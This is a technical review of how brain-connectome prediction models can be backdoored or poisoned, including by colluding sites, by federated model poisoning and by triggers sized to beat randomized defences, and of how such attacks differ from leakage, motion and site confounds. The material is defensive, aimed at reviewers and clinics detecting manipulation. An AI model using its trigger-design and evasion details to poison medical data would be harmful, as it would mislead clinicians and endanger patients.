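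Comparing scores works better than comparing diagnoses. In the example above, leaving out the attacker's site lowers the score of a patient with the trigger by 0.72. Suppose that leaving out an honest site typically changes a score by 0.03, in a random direction. The attack is then easy to see in the scores. But if the tester compares only diagnoses, roughly one ordinary person in seven will get a different diagnosis from at least one model, because their score is near zero. The tester can also check whether the flagged cases keep pointing to the same site, since chance disagreements should be spread across sites.

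The method takes little computation for linear models but could take a lot for large neural networks. It also needs a test case that contains the trigger. Without one, the models' predictions all agree and the dataset looks clean.

For linear models, comparing the weights might avoid this problem. Under the same assumptions, leaving out an honest site shifts the weight vector by a distance of about 0.15, compared with about 0.39 for the attacker's site. A reviewer could therefore look for a site with an unusually large influence before anyone uses the model. This is only a calculation, and the method still needs testing on real connectomes.

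Two colluding sites can defeat the method. If both plant the same trigger in all their controls, the trigger raises a patient's score by 0.86 in a model trained on every site and by 0.73 when one of the two is left out. All 21 models misclassify almost every patient with the trigger. Training a separate model without each possible pair of sites would catch this, but that takes 210 models, and doing the same for groups of three takes 1,330. A provenance record is better protection against someone who alters the pooled dataset after the sites have submitted their data, because that person can spread the trigger across all the sites.

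Site correction can also undermine the method. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* warns that it can carry information from a held-out site into training, so the tester should redo the correction for each model without that site.

This check can also flag a site with unmanipulated data. If one hospital supplies most of the patients with a rare form of an illness, leaving it out of training should change the predictions for similar patients. The reviewer should examine a flagged site's data before deciding whether to discard it, because discarding it could make the model worse for those patients.

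### Adding noise and rounding

Randomized discretization is meant to erase the trigger rather than find its source. Zhang and Liang designed it in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (2019) to protect image classifiers from changes to new inputs. It adds random noise to each value and rounds the result to one of a few levels before classification. With levels 0.2 apart, for example, edge values of 0.31 and 0.32 both become 0.4 if the noise is negligible.

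Rounding edge values to levels 0.2 apart is unlikely to remove a trigger that changes every edge by 0.011. The trigger moves only about 5% of edges to a different level, but each of those edges moves by the full 0.2. The average change is therefore still 0.011, and a linear model adds it up over all 35,778 edges.

The noise weakens the trigger a little. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and levels 0.2 apart, the spread of each edge's values across people grows from 0.2 to about 0.23. If the modeller treats the training data the same way, k falls from 100 to 75, and the trigger planted by one site raises a patient's score by 0.65 instead of 0.72. Stronger noise would weaken the trigger further, but it would also hide the real differences between patients and controls, which, like the trigger, are small and spread over many edges.

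Rosenblatt and Scheinost found that the defence helped, so this calculation may be too pessimistic for some triggers or models. Another drawback of the defence is that the same connectome can get a different diagnosis on each run. Averaging many runs makes the result more stable, but it also cancels the added noise and leaves the trigger in place.

An attacker who knows about the defence can also use a bigger change. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested several related defences on 100 photographs. A distortion below 0.02 defeated the defences that didn't use randomness, while two of the randomized ones required more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the setting. These attacks altered new inputs rather than planting backdoors, but someone planting a trigger could also make it larger to overcome a randomized defence.

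### When hospitals share models instead of scans

In federated training, each hospital keeps its scans and shares only model parameters. *A Privacy-Preserving Domain Adversarial Federated learning for multi-site brain functional connectivity analysis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for diagnosing autism and Alzheimer's disease. A central site with labelled data sends its model to the other sites, which update it using their own unlabelled scans. These sites add random noise to the updated parameters to protect privacy, then return them to the central site, which combines them.

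Keeping raw scans at each hospital and adding privacy noise to the shared model parameters protects patients' data but makes a backdoor harder to investigate. The central site can't recompute anyone's connectome from the raw scans, and the noise can hide small irregularities in the parameters. To leave out one site at a time, the hospitals would have to repeat the whole joint training once for each site.

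A dishonest hospital can also directly change the parameters it sends to the central site. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) calls this model poisoning and distinguishes it from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the local dataset. If the central site averages the parameters from 21 hospitals, one hospital can shift the joint model by any chosen amount if it sends a change 21 times as large. Such a change would stand out, so attackers limit its size, as *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes.

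The central site can defend against poisoned updates by taking the median of each parameter across hospitals, or by dropping the highest and lowest values before averaging. *BackFed* (2025) tested such methods on image data and found that they could not effectively stop attackers who sent poisoned updates repeatedly. In its tests, no method of combining updates reliably stopped attacks that optimised the trigger. Connectomes may be harder to protect, because real differences between scanners and patients make honest hospitals' updates disagree, which makes poisoned updates harder to distinguish from honest ones.

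Those differences can also work against the attacker. *FL-CLEANER* notes that when an attacker's data are unrepresentative of the whole, later rounds of training can easily overwrite the backdoor. This protection is weaker in a small group of hospitals that all take part in every round, because a dishonest hospital can keep replanting the backdoor.

Abtahi and colleagues consider a hypothetical network of 20 to 50 hospitals, one of which poisons a shared model for classifying tissue samples. They estimate that finding the problem would take more than a year, based on expert judgement rather than measurement. They suggest having staff monitor which hospitals' models cause unusual disagreement, which is similar to leaving out one site at a time. They describe this proposal as unvalidated.

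A hospital can also acquire a backdoor by downloading a pretrained model, and it may then have no training data to check. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) calls this a growing and unaddressed risk in neurotechnology, and gives the EEG model LaBraM as an example of a publicly distributed model. Retraining a downloaded model on trusted local scans may not remove a backdoor. Abtahi and colleagues report that backdoors in medical imaging models can survive later training.

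## Separating manipulation from ordinary error

When a connectome model looks too accurate, or fails on new people, the cause is usually innocent. Data leakage, for example, is common. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt and colleagues cite a review that found leakage in 329 papers across 17 fields. A reviewer should rule out leakage, confounds and luck in a small sample before suspecting manipulation, because each can inflate accuracy as an attack does.

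### How much leakage changes a result

Rosenblatt and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by deliberately adding five forms of it to otherwise carefully built models. They used functional connectomes from ABCD, PNC, the Healthy Brain Network and the Human Connectome Project's developmental sample (HCPD). Each model was a ridge regression that used 5% of the edges, and they measured its accuracy with five-fold cross-validation. The table shows how each form of leakage changed the correlation between predicted and observed scores in HCPD, which had 424 to 605 participants depending on the outcome. The last column gives the range across all four datasets and three outcomes.

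| Form of leakage | Attention problems (0.01 without leakage) | Matrix reasoning (0.30) | Age (0.80) | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the edges with everyone's data, including the test participants' | +0.47 | +0.17 | +0.03 | +0.03 to +0.52 |
| Duplicating 20% of participants, so that copies can fall in both training and test data | +0.28 | +0.14 | +0.04 | +0.04 to +0.29 |
| Putting members of one family in different folds | +0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 to +0.02 |
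| Correcting for scanner site with everyone's data | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 | −0.01 to 0 |
| Removing the effects of covariates with everyone's data | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0 |

Selecting edges using all participants' data, including the test data, made a model of attention problems with no predictive value appear to predict them with a correlation of 0.48. The coefficient of determination, q², also rose from −0.13 to 0.22, so a respectable q² does not rule out this mistake.

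The effect is so large because many small chance correlations add up. In a dataset of 500 people, an edge with no real relation to the outcome correlates with it at about ±0.045 by chance. The top 5% of 35,778 such edges, nearly 1,800, have correlations that average 0.10 in size. Because the test participants' data were used to choose these edges, the chance correlations are present in the test folds too. If the edges varied independently, adding them up would give predictions that correlate with the outcome at about 0.98. Real edges are heavily correlated with one another, which is probably why the measured inflation was smaller.

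Leakage does the most harm where the real signal is weakest, as it is for most psychiatric symptoms. Rosenblatt and colleagues mention a paper, cited 254 times, whose model for predicting suicidal thoughts in young people lost all its predictive power once other researchers corrected the feature selection. The publisher has since retracted the paper. The mistake can be less obvious than a misplaced line of code, as when a team tests which brain networks differ between patients and controls in the whole dataset, then builds a model from those networks and cross-validates only the model.

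Leaky covariate correction lowers accuracy instead, probably because a regression on the whole dataset forces the corrected values to average zero across all participants. If the training participants average slightly above zero, the test participants must average slightly below it, which shifts predictions in the wrong direction.

The small effects in the table depend on the datasets. Most participants in ABCD and HCPD had no relatives in the sample. When Rosenblatt and colleagues kept only ABCD's 563 pairs of twins, splitting families raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other outcomes. They also expect leaky site correction to matter much more if one site scanned all the patients and another all the controls.

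Small samples make the effect of leakage hard to predict. With 100 ABCD participants and a single round of cross-validation, splitting families between training and test data changed the correlation for matrix reasoning by −0.34 to +0.25. With 400 participants, the range was −0.12 to +0.13. Averaging over many random splits narrows these ranges, but it doesn't remove the inflated performance caused by leaky feature selection or duplicated participants.

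Reviewers can find many of these errors by reading the code. If they can also run it, a quick test is to shuffle the outcomes between people and repeat the entire analysis, including the choice of edges. The shuffled outcomes are unrelated to the brain data, so accuracy should average out at chance. If it stays well above chance, information is leaking from the test data. Accuracy on an enhanced dataset does fall to chance, so the test also helps to separate leakage from manipulation. The test only works if the shuffling comes before every step that uses the outcome. If the reviewer keeps the edges chosen with the real outcomes, the test will miss the leak.

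### Several scans of one person

A common study design has nearly the same effect as carelessly duplicating participants. Many datasets contain two or more scans per person, and a functional connectome is distinctive enough to identify the person it came from. If one scan is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can match the two and repeat the diagnosis from the training data.

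Orlichenko, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results*, measured the worst case, in which every person has one scan in each part.

| Dataset and task | Without using the scan | People kept separate | Same people in both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibromyalgia or healthy, 66 women | 51% | 61% | 86% |
| Schizophrenia or healthy, 442 people | 50% | 78% | 89% |
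| Sex, UK Biobank | 53% | 82% | 89% |
| Age, UK Biobank (typical error) | 7.7 years | 5.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Achievement test, PNC (typical error) | 14.6 points | 14.5 points | 11.0 points |

In the UK Biobank, a model that could recognise people needed only 50 training participants to match a model without this advantage that was trained on 10,000. The schizophrenia dataset had one scan per person, so the researchers cut each scan into windows of 50 time points, computed a connectome from each window and treated the windows as separate people. Researchers who study "dynamic" connectivity, or how correlations change during a scan, routinely use such windows, so they can make this mistake even when each person is scanned only once.

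The remedy is to assign each person to a single fold, with all their scans or windows, instead of assigning scans separately. If there are more connectomes than people, a reviewer should ask how the authors split the data. The shuffling test also works here if each person keeps the same random diagnosis on every scan, because a model that recognises people will still score well.

### The ordinary drop on held-out people

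Published accuracy tends to be too high even when there is no identifiable mistake. *Feeding the machine* (Cwiek, Rajtmajer and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 250 studies that used resting-state connectomes to classify brain disorders. Median accuracy was 97.1% in the only eight studies with no validation, 86.8% under cross-validation, and 73.9% on a "lockbox", a set of people whose data the researchers left untouched until the model was final.

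A drop of about 13 percentage points between cross-validation and a lockbox is therefore normal and is little evidence of misconduct. One common cause is that researchers try many settings and keep the one with the best cross-validated accuracy, which tunes the model to the quirks of their dataset. The 13-point figure is rough, though, because the two medians come from mostly different studies. Only 44 studies had a lockbox, and 32 of them reported both figures. Half of the lockboxes contained 39 people or fewer, and with 39 people the standard error of a 74% accuracy is seven points.

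A lockbox is good protection against overtuning but, like cross-validation, gives none against an enhancement attack on the whole dataset.

### Unintended changes to the connectome

Head motion can resemble an enhancement attack, which adds a pattern whose strength depends on the diagnosis. The strength of the pattern added by motion depends on how much a person moved, and people with autism or ADHD tend to move more. Motion weakens correlations between distant brain regions, and some researchers mistook this for a feature of autism.

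In *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*, Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025) studied how much motion still affects brain scans after the data are cleaned. In the ABCD dataset, motion explained 73% of the variation in signal between children after minimal processing and 23% after the dataset's standard cleaning. They then examined 45 traits in 7,270 children by splitting each child's scan into its high-motion and low-motion halves. A trait such as weight doesn't change within a scan, so if its association with the connectome differs between the two halves, motion is affecting that association.

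Without further correction, motion exaggerated the associations of 19 of the 45 traits and weakened those of 17, with some traits in both groups. Discarding every time point at which the head moved 0.2 mm or more cut the number of traits with exaggerated associations to one, but did not reduce the number with weakened associations.

These results allow a rough comparison with deliberate manipulation. In the constructed example of an enhancement attack, a difference of 0.04 standard deviations between patients and controls on every edge gave 87% accuracy. In ABCD, the 2% of edges most affected by motion had a correlation with it of at least 0.04. If patients moved one standard deviation more than controls, the groups would therefore differ by at least 0.04 standard deviations on those edges. For about 700 edges, which is 2% of a connectome with 35,778, the same formula gives 56% accuracy with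 250 training participants and 70% with an unlimited number, assuming a difference of exactly 0.04 on each edge. Motion can thus shift some edges as much as a deliberate change does, but too few of them to produce near-perfect accuracy this way.

A reviewer could also use the split-scan idea to check a finished model, by computing one connectome from each half of a person's scan and running both through the model. If the model consistently scores the half with more motion as more patient-like, it is partly detecting movement.

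Larger samples don't necessarily cancel out poor scans. The Transmitter's *Poor image quality introduces systematic bias into large neuroimaging datasets* describes how Joshua Roffman's team at Harvard rated 10,295 structural scans from ABCD by eye, then compared brain volume in children with and without aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour. The 4,600 best scans showed significant differences in three regions. Adding scans of moderate quality raised the number to 21, and using all the scans raised it to 43.

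Including more children also increases statistical power, so the effects in some of the extra regions may be real. Roffman considers nine of these regions credible because their effect sizes stayed stable. In other regions the effect size more than doubled, which a larger sample alone should not cause. These figures don't transfer to connectomes because the measurements were of cortical anatomy, but the same test can be used on connectome data by repeating the analysis with progressively stricter quality limits and checking whether the effect shrinks.

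In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) used repeat scans of participants who travelled between sites to separate differences in equipment from differences in the people each site recruits. Each altered functional connectivity at least as much as psychiatric disorders did. A model can therefore learn to recognise the hospital if one hospital supplies most of the patients and another most of the controls.

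Ordinary statistical correction may leave some of this behind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks*, derive what happens when researchers estimate the effect of a covariate, such as age, once for all sites. At any one site, the remaining false difference between patients and controls on an edge is

(effect of the covariate at that site − pooled effect) × (difference in the covariate between patients and controls).

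Suppose that an edge changes by 0.06 standard deviations for each standard deviation of age at one site, but the pooled estimate of this effect is only 0.02. If patients at that site are one standard deviation older than controls, correcting for age with the pooled estimate leaves a false difference of 0.04 standard deviations between the groups, the same as in the constructed attack.

Testing a model on sites absent from its training data gives a more realistic estimate of its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues did this for autism diagnosis in ABIDE, 18 existing methods reached 50% to 61%, and their own method reached 65%. If a paper reports 90% on ABIDE with sites mixed between training and test data, the most likely explanations are site effects or leakage.

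**Processing choices.** In the same experiments, a standard graph network's accuracy fell from 58.6% with an anatomical atlas to 50.4% with an atlas of 200 functional regions, while another method's rose from 60.8% to 61.9%. Accuracy also varied by several points between held-out sites, so part of these differences may be noise. *Comprehensive evaluation of pipelines for classification* (2025) combined six atlases with four ways of estimating connectivity and several site corrections. It attributes the lack of an accepted biomarker of depression partly to the variety of such choices.

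Whether to correct for covariates is another legitimate choice that changes the result. In HCPD, Rosenblatt and colleagues' correlations rose by 0.05 or 0.06 when they did not correct for covariates, with no leakage involved. Two honest laboratories could easily differ by that much.

**Numerical differences.** The same software can give different answers on different computers. *File-based localization of numerical perturbations in data analysis pipelines* explains that changes in the operating system, hardware or the way a computation runs in parallel alter tiny rounding errors, which can grow over hundreds of processing steps. Simulated errors of this kind produced the wide swings in accuracy reported in *Numerical uncertainty in analytical pipelines lead to impactful variability in brain networks*.

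**The person's state.** A healthy person's connectome also changes from day to day. *Quantification of brain functional connectivity deviations in individuals* lists breathing, blood pressure, time of day, the menstrual cycle, drugs, mood and mind-wandering among the causes. In Orlichenko and colleagues' data, which included 3,843 PNC scans made during rest and two tasks, a scan's closest match was another scan of the same person only 62.5% of the time. An altered copy that correlates with its original at 0.99 is almost certainly closer to it than a second genuine scan would be. Natural variation is thus much larger than a targeted change, but most of it is not aligned with the diagnosis or the model's weights.

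### Predicting neighbourhood instead of intelligence

A confound is a variable related to both the brain data and the outcome, so a model can predict the outcome without using any information specific to it. A striking recent example concerns intelligence, which had been one of the outcomes the field could predict more dependably.

In *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics*, Marek and colleagues (2026) related functional connectivity in the ABCD study to 649 characteristics of the children and their surroundings. Of the 40 characteristics with the strongest associations, 37 were socioeconomic, and the strongest was social and economic opportunity in the child's neighbourhood. Connectomes predicted IQ scores with a correlation of 0.36, which fell to 0.23 after the researchers removed the part of IQ related to neighbourhood.

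The adjustment alone doesn't prove confounding. If poor sleep or stress in deprived neighbourhoods changes the brain, and those changes lower test scores, then adjusting for neighbourhood removes a real link between brain and score. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers trained models on three groups of 579 children with matching IQ distributions and tested the models on children from all backgrounds.

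| Training group | Correlation with IQ in new children |
|---|---|
| All neighbourhoods | 0.30 |
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods only | 0.30 |
| Advantaged neighbourhoods only | 0.01 |

IQ varied as much in the advantaged group as in the others, but there it was almost unrelated to neighbourhood. Without that relation, the model learned nothing that generalized. Models trained to predict IQ in the wider sample predicted neighbourhood better than they predicted IQ, a result known as shortcut learning.

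Marek and colleagues also point out that the edges associated with IQ lay mostly in motor and sensory regions and resembled maps of sleep and arousal, whereas reasoning depends on frontal and parietal regions. This anatomical evidence is weaker, because the adjusted map resembled a map of reasoning only slightly (correlation of 0.16, p = 0.045).

External validation can miss the shortcut. For models trained on advantaged children, the correlation between predicted and actual IQ was only 0.03 in the adults of the Human Connectome Project, but it rose to about 0.20 as the training group included more disadvantaged children. The confounded model would have seemed better if judged only by its performance in a second dataset.

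A model's average performance can also hide its errors on people for whom a shortcut fails. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) questions the assumption that a single relationship between brain and trait holds for everyone. A reviewer should therefore check errors separately for groups such as high-scoring children from poor neighbourhoods, for whom the confound predicts the wrong outcome.

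### Choosing the second dataset

External validation is the main check on all these problems, but what a failure means depends heavily on the choice of dataset.

When a model does poorly on a second dataset, any differences in age, scanner, task or questionnaire could explain the result. In *Choosing explanation over performance*, models of intelligence trained on 610 HCP participants performed consistently in another 196 from the same project. They did substantially worse in a Dutch collection that used different scanner tasks and intelligence tests. That drop doesn't show that anything was wrong with the original models.

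The best design uses two outside datasets. One should resemble the original as closely as possible in its population, scans and outcome measure, so that if the model fails on it, the failure points to a problem in the original data or analysis. The other should remove the most worrying confound, for example by using patients and controls who moved equally little during scanning, or a sample in which income and test scores are unrelated. In both datasets, outcomes should be measured without knowledge of the model's predictions, and no participants should also appear in the training data. Public collections overlap more often than their names suggest, since some pool scans from older studies.

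A model's accuracy doesn't always fall steeply on a new dataset, and it can even rise. Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data*, tested models across datasets with substantial differences. Neuroscience News' *Building Better Brain Imaging Models for Broader Clinical Use* reports that the best predictions for two of the datasets came from models trained on another one.

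### How many people the test needs

Most external validation studies have been too small. *In probing brain-behavior nexus, big datasets are better* (Locklear, 2024) describes a Yale study that repeatedly drew training and test samples of different sizes from six neuroimaging datasets. The median published study had trained on 129 people and tested on 108. Samples of that size were adequate for predicting age, but they would miss a real relationship 51% of the time when it was of medium strength, as with working memory, and 91% of the time when it was weak, as with attention problems.

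Part of this follows from a standard formula. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at p < 0.05, the test set needs about

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3

people, where z is the Fisher transform of r.

| True correlation in the new dataset | People needed for an 80% chance | Chance of detecting it with 108 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 47 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 85 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 194 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 783 | 18% |
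| 0.05 | about 3,100 | 7% |

The formula covers only the test set. A model trained on too few people has noisier weights, which lowers its true correlation in new data and means the test set must be even larger. The Yale researchers therefore recommend hundreds to thousands of people in both the training and test sets for outcomes with weaker correlations.

Researchers have disagreed about when smaller samples are enough. Spisak and colleagues argued in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that proper cross-validation removes the inflation found in small studies, and they got replicable results in HCP with 75 to 500 people for five of six outcomes. The researchers they had criticised ran the same code on ABCD and reported in a published reply that only 31% of associations were replicable with 1,000 training participants. They also pointed out that the five successful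 outcomes were age and closely related cognitive tests. The two results are compatible, since a few hundred people may be enough for general cognition in high-quality data but are too few for most measures of mental health.

Typical new studies fall far short of either standard. According to *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, three quarters of the newly collected samples in that year's studies had 141 people or fewer. The resources spent on those 318 studies could instead have produced 63 samples of 343 people, each large enough to detect a correlation of 0.15.

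A sample large enough to detect a correlation above zero may still be too small to estimate it precisely. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley and colleagues recommend choosing a sample large enough to estimate performance precisely, and calculating its size for the specific model instead of using a rule of thumb. For example, estimating a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.1 takes about 320 people.

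### Reading a drop

A fall in accuracy needs a margin of error before it needs an explanation. For two correlations, the reviewer applies the Fisher transform to each, takes the difference and divides it by

√(1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)).

Suppose a model has a cross-validated correlation of 0.35 in 129 people and a correlation of 0.15 when tested on 108 new ones. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the folds of a cross-validation share most of their training data.

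We should also expect some fall when the first result comes from a small sample. *Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* reports the strongest correlation between a single edge and fluid intelligence in each of three datasets: 0.21 in 900 people, 0.12 in 3,928 and 0.07 in 32,725. The largest of many thousands of correlations is partly due to chance, especially in small samples.

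If the fall is real, retraining helps to explain it. *Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* did this with ABCD and a second cohort called Generation R. The researchers trained a separate model on Generation R, applied ABCD's weights to the same participants, and measured how well the two sets of scores agreed. They also ran the comparison in the other direction. If the old weights fail but a new model works, the outcome is predictable, and the original weights are probably too specific to one scanner, population or sample. If both fail in a large, well-matched dataset, the original result may have been spurious.

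Successful external validation also needs careful interpretation. It is evidence that a model predicts something, but it doesn't show that the model's edges are the important ones for the trait. In their 2026 study, Adkinson and colleagues built models that shared no edges and tested them in outside datasets. A model of executive function trained on PNC using the ninth tenth of the ranked edges predicted scores in HCPD at 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the top tenth.

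### Matching symptoms to causes

The table summarizes these checks, assuming a single cause and a second dataset large enough to give a clear answer. The entries for shuffling and recomputation follow from how each error works, and no published study has compared all four causes.

| Check | Leakage | Confound | Enhancement attack | Luck in a small sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat cross-validation with new random splits | Stays high | Stable | Stable | Often varies widely |
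| Shuffle outcomes between people and rerun everything | Stays above chance | Falls to chance | Falls to chance | Centres on chance, with a wide spread |
| Correct the split and the edge selection | Falls | No change | No change | Little change |
| Match patients and controls on motion, site and background | Little change | Falls | Little change | Unpredictable |
| Compare with connectomes recomputed from raw scans | They match | They match | Differences follow the outcome, if the alteration came after the scan | They match |
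| Test on a second dataset with the same confound | Falls | Holds up | Falls | Falls |
| Test on a second dataset without the confound | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The last two rows show the limits of external validation. Leakage, enhancement and luck all produce a model that works on the original dataset and fails on others, and the size of the drop doesn't distinguish between them. Feature leakage alone can account for the difference between 0.48 and 0.01. External validation also can't distinguish a real effect from a confound that is present in both datasets.

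Partial enhancement is especially hard to recognise. If somebody manipulates the data to raise a true correlation from 0.2 to 0.35, external validation will return about 0.2, and the drop will look like ordinary optimism in the original estimate. The reviewer will then have the right estimate of the model's performance without knowing that the data were manipulated.

The easiest checks should come first. Counting people and scans takes minutes, and rerunning the code with shuffled outcomes takes little longer for a linear model. Matching on motion and site needs only information that a careful study already records. If the result passes those checks but does not replicate in a large, similar dataset, the main remaining explanations are chance and altered data. The most direct way to tell them apart is to recompute a few connectomes from the raw scans.

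## Deciding whether a model is fit for clinical use

Doctors already use functional connectivity to plan brain surgery and aim brain stimulation, but so far only researchers use connectomes to predict a diagnosis or a patient's response to treatment.

### What doctors use in 2026

Two products help surgeons avoid damaging important parts of the brain. One is Quicktome, a cloud-based program that turns diffusion scans into three-dimensional maps of white-matter tracts. It also maps the networks for movement, language and vision from resting-state scans, according to Innolitics, whose website reproduces records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA cleared these functional maps in May 2023. Pipeline's *FDA Clears New MRI Based Functional Brain Analysis Technology*, a reprinted company announcement, describes Quicktome's tools for detecting outliers and biomarkers as experimental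 and for research only.

The other surgical product, Cirrus, makes the same three kinds of functional map. According to the FDA (2025) clearance documents, its maker compared the movement and language maps with those in published studies and found average spatial correlations of 0.83 and 0.79. It compared the vision maps with maps made while 26 patients did a task, and the AUROC was 0.84. These figures measure whether the software finds the right part of the brain, whereas a predictive model would need evidence that it can tell who is ill.

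The documents also warn that Cirrus maps vary between repeat scans of healthy people and should supplement direct mapping, not replace it. A surgeon can check a doubtful map by other means, such as stimulating the exposed brain. A psychiatrist given a prediction that a drug will work has no comparable check until the patient has tried the drug.

In brain stimulation, the main example is Stanford accelerated intelligent neuromodulation therapy (SAINT), which treats depression with magnetic pulses to the left prefrontal cortex. The FDA cleared it on 1 September 2022 (FDA, 2022). Bentzley (2026), who co-founded the company that makes SAINT, explains in *Rapid Remission in Treatment-Resistant Depression With Accelerated TMS* that it uses structural and functional scans to find an individual target in each patient's brain.

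SAINT seems to work well. Psychiatric News reported in 2022 that, four weeks after treatment, 69% of trial participants had improved by at least half and 46% were in remission. These results don't show how much the connectivity map contributed, because SAINT also differs from standard treatment in its schedule and pulse strength. The Clinical TMS Society, a professional body, said it was unknown whether standard targeting would do as well. Newer evidence favours the maps. *Individualized Connectivity-Based Targeting With Accelerated TMS Effective for Depression* (Gotkine, 2026) reports that choosing the target from each patient's connectivity improved the results of accelerated stimulation.

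SAINT's output determines where the pulses go, although it does not predict a diagnosis or a response. Suppose targeting software chooses between two spots by their correlation with a reference region, and the values are −0.31 and −0.30. A change of slightly more than 0.01 would reverse the choice. The harm would probably be small, because the two spots were almost equally good by that measure, and sending the pulses to a clearly worse spot would take a larger change. This is only a guess about how target selection would behave, because the published attacks on connectome models were aimed at diagnoses and scores.

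Predictive models are much further from clinical use. *Machine learning combined with resting-state functional MRI to characterize functional brain differences*, a 2026 study of depression after stroke, compared nine models and presented the best one as exploratory, not as a diagnostic tool ready for clinics.

### What a false claim would cost

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an illness. A developer claims that a connectome model has 99% sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and 99% specificity (the share of well people it correctly clears). But the developer's dataset contains a planted pattern, and both figures are really 60%. A gap this large is realistic, since Rosenblatt and colleagues' enhancement attacks raised accuracy from about 50% to about 99%.

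| | Claimed performance | True performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 99 | 60 |
| Ill patients missed | 1 | 40 |
| Well patients flagged | 9 | 360 |
| Well patients cleared | 891 | 540 |
| Positive results that are right | 92% | 14% |
| Negative results that are right | 99.9% | 93% |

The clinic would wrongly flag 360 people instead of nine, and would miss 40 ill people instead of one. A positive result would raise a patient's probability of being ill only from 10% to 14%, and a negative result would lower it only to 7%. The scan should therefore change a doctor's decision only if the doctor's threshold for acting is between 7% and 14%. With the claimed performance, that range would be 0.1% to 92%.

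Overall accuracy does not show much of this. Telling everybody they are well would be 90% accurate, compared with 60% for the true model. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives a similar example with 100 cases, ten of them positive. The classifier has 85% accuracy and 89% specificity, but it finds only five of the ten positive cases, and only a third of its positive results are correct.

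The chance that a positive result is right depends as much on the share of people tested who are ill as on the model. Many research datasets contain similar numbers of patients and controls, and in such a sample 60% of the true model's positive results would be right, compared with 14% in the clinic. If only 1% of the clinic's patients were ill, even a model with a genuine 99% sensitivity and specificity would be wrong in half of its positive results. A clinic should therefore recalculate the percentage of positive results that would be right for its own patients before it considers buying a model.

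Counting positive results could expose the false claim quickly, before any diagnoses are confirmed. If the claim were true, the model would flag about five of the clinic's first 50 patients, but it would actually flag about 21. The count wouldn't reveal an attack on a few patients, or a worthless model whose developer had set the cut-off to flag a plausible number of people.

### Whether the explanation survives

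Developers often support a prediction with a map of the edges that contributed most to it. If the map highlights regions that other research links to the illness, the model seems more trustworthy. The study of depression after stroke makes this argument for its model, which relied mainly on regions and connections with a plausible role in the illness.

Adkinson and colleagues found that models built on different tenths of the edges were often similarly accurate but pointed to different brain networks, which is a strong reason for caution. For executive function in the Philadelphia data, the network map from the top tenth of edges explained only 0.5% of the variation in the map from the third tenth. Across all pairs of maps, the average was 13%. Connections between visual association and frontoparietal networks were prominent in the top tenth but less so in the next four, so a researcher who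 looked only at the top tenth would have drawn a different conclusion about which networks were important.

In two thirds of the comparisons, the maps from ridge regression models trained on all the edges most resembled a map from one of the lower tenths, not the top one. Adkinson and colleagues think the likely cause is redundancy. The strongest edges tend to carry the same information, so a group of weaker but less similar edges can predict just as well. They also mention that the lower-ranked edges may be more affected by confounds.

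The weights of a linear model are an especially poor explanation, because an edge can get a large weight merely by cancelling noise in another edge. The Haufe transform replaces each weight with a measure of how the edge varies with the model's predictions:

aᵢ = cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / var(ŷ),

where xᵢ is the value of edge i and ŷ is the prediction. This removes the problem of noise-cancelling edges, but Wu and colleagues report that even transformed weights have shown low stability between cross-validation folds and between datasets. Larger samples may help.

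A plausible map also doesn't rule out manipulation. Wu and colleagues point out that an enhancement attack can teach a model relationships that the original data don't contain. Someone who knows the literature on depression could plant a pattern in the edges that reviewers expect to see.

Unstable explanations matter most when someone wants to treat the brain regions a model highlights. Magnetic stimulation doesn't easily reach deep structures, so Adkinson and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked edges nearer the surface might be more accessible targets. But they caution that edges that predict a symptom don't necessarily cause it. A target taken from a predictive model is therefore a hypothesis to test in a clinical trial.

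To test a model's explanation, a reviewer can train the model on many random halves of the data and correlate the resulting maps. If the correlations are low, the clinic shouldn't show doctors a map as the reason for a patient's result, though the predictions may still be good.

### How realistic is the threat?

Researchers disagree about whether clinics should worry about such manipulation. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) consider adversarial attacks a minor concern for clinical MRI because the systems are typically closed and password-protected (*Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*). Wu and colleagues add that an attacker needs the model's parameters, that nobody has found an attack in the field, and that practical use is still far off.

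Passwords protect a scanner well against tampering by strangers, but they do little against staff who have the password, and those staff may be the people with something to gain. Scans also leave the scanner, and each transfer needs its own protection. Quicktome imports scans from the hospital's image archive into the cloud and sends its maps back, and Cirrus runs inside another company's or hospital's computing system.

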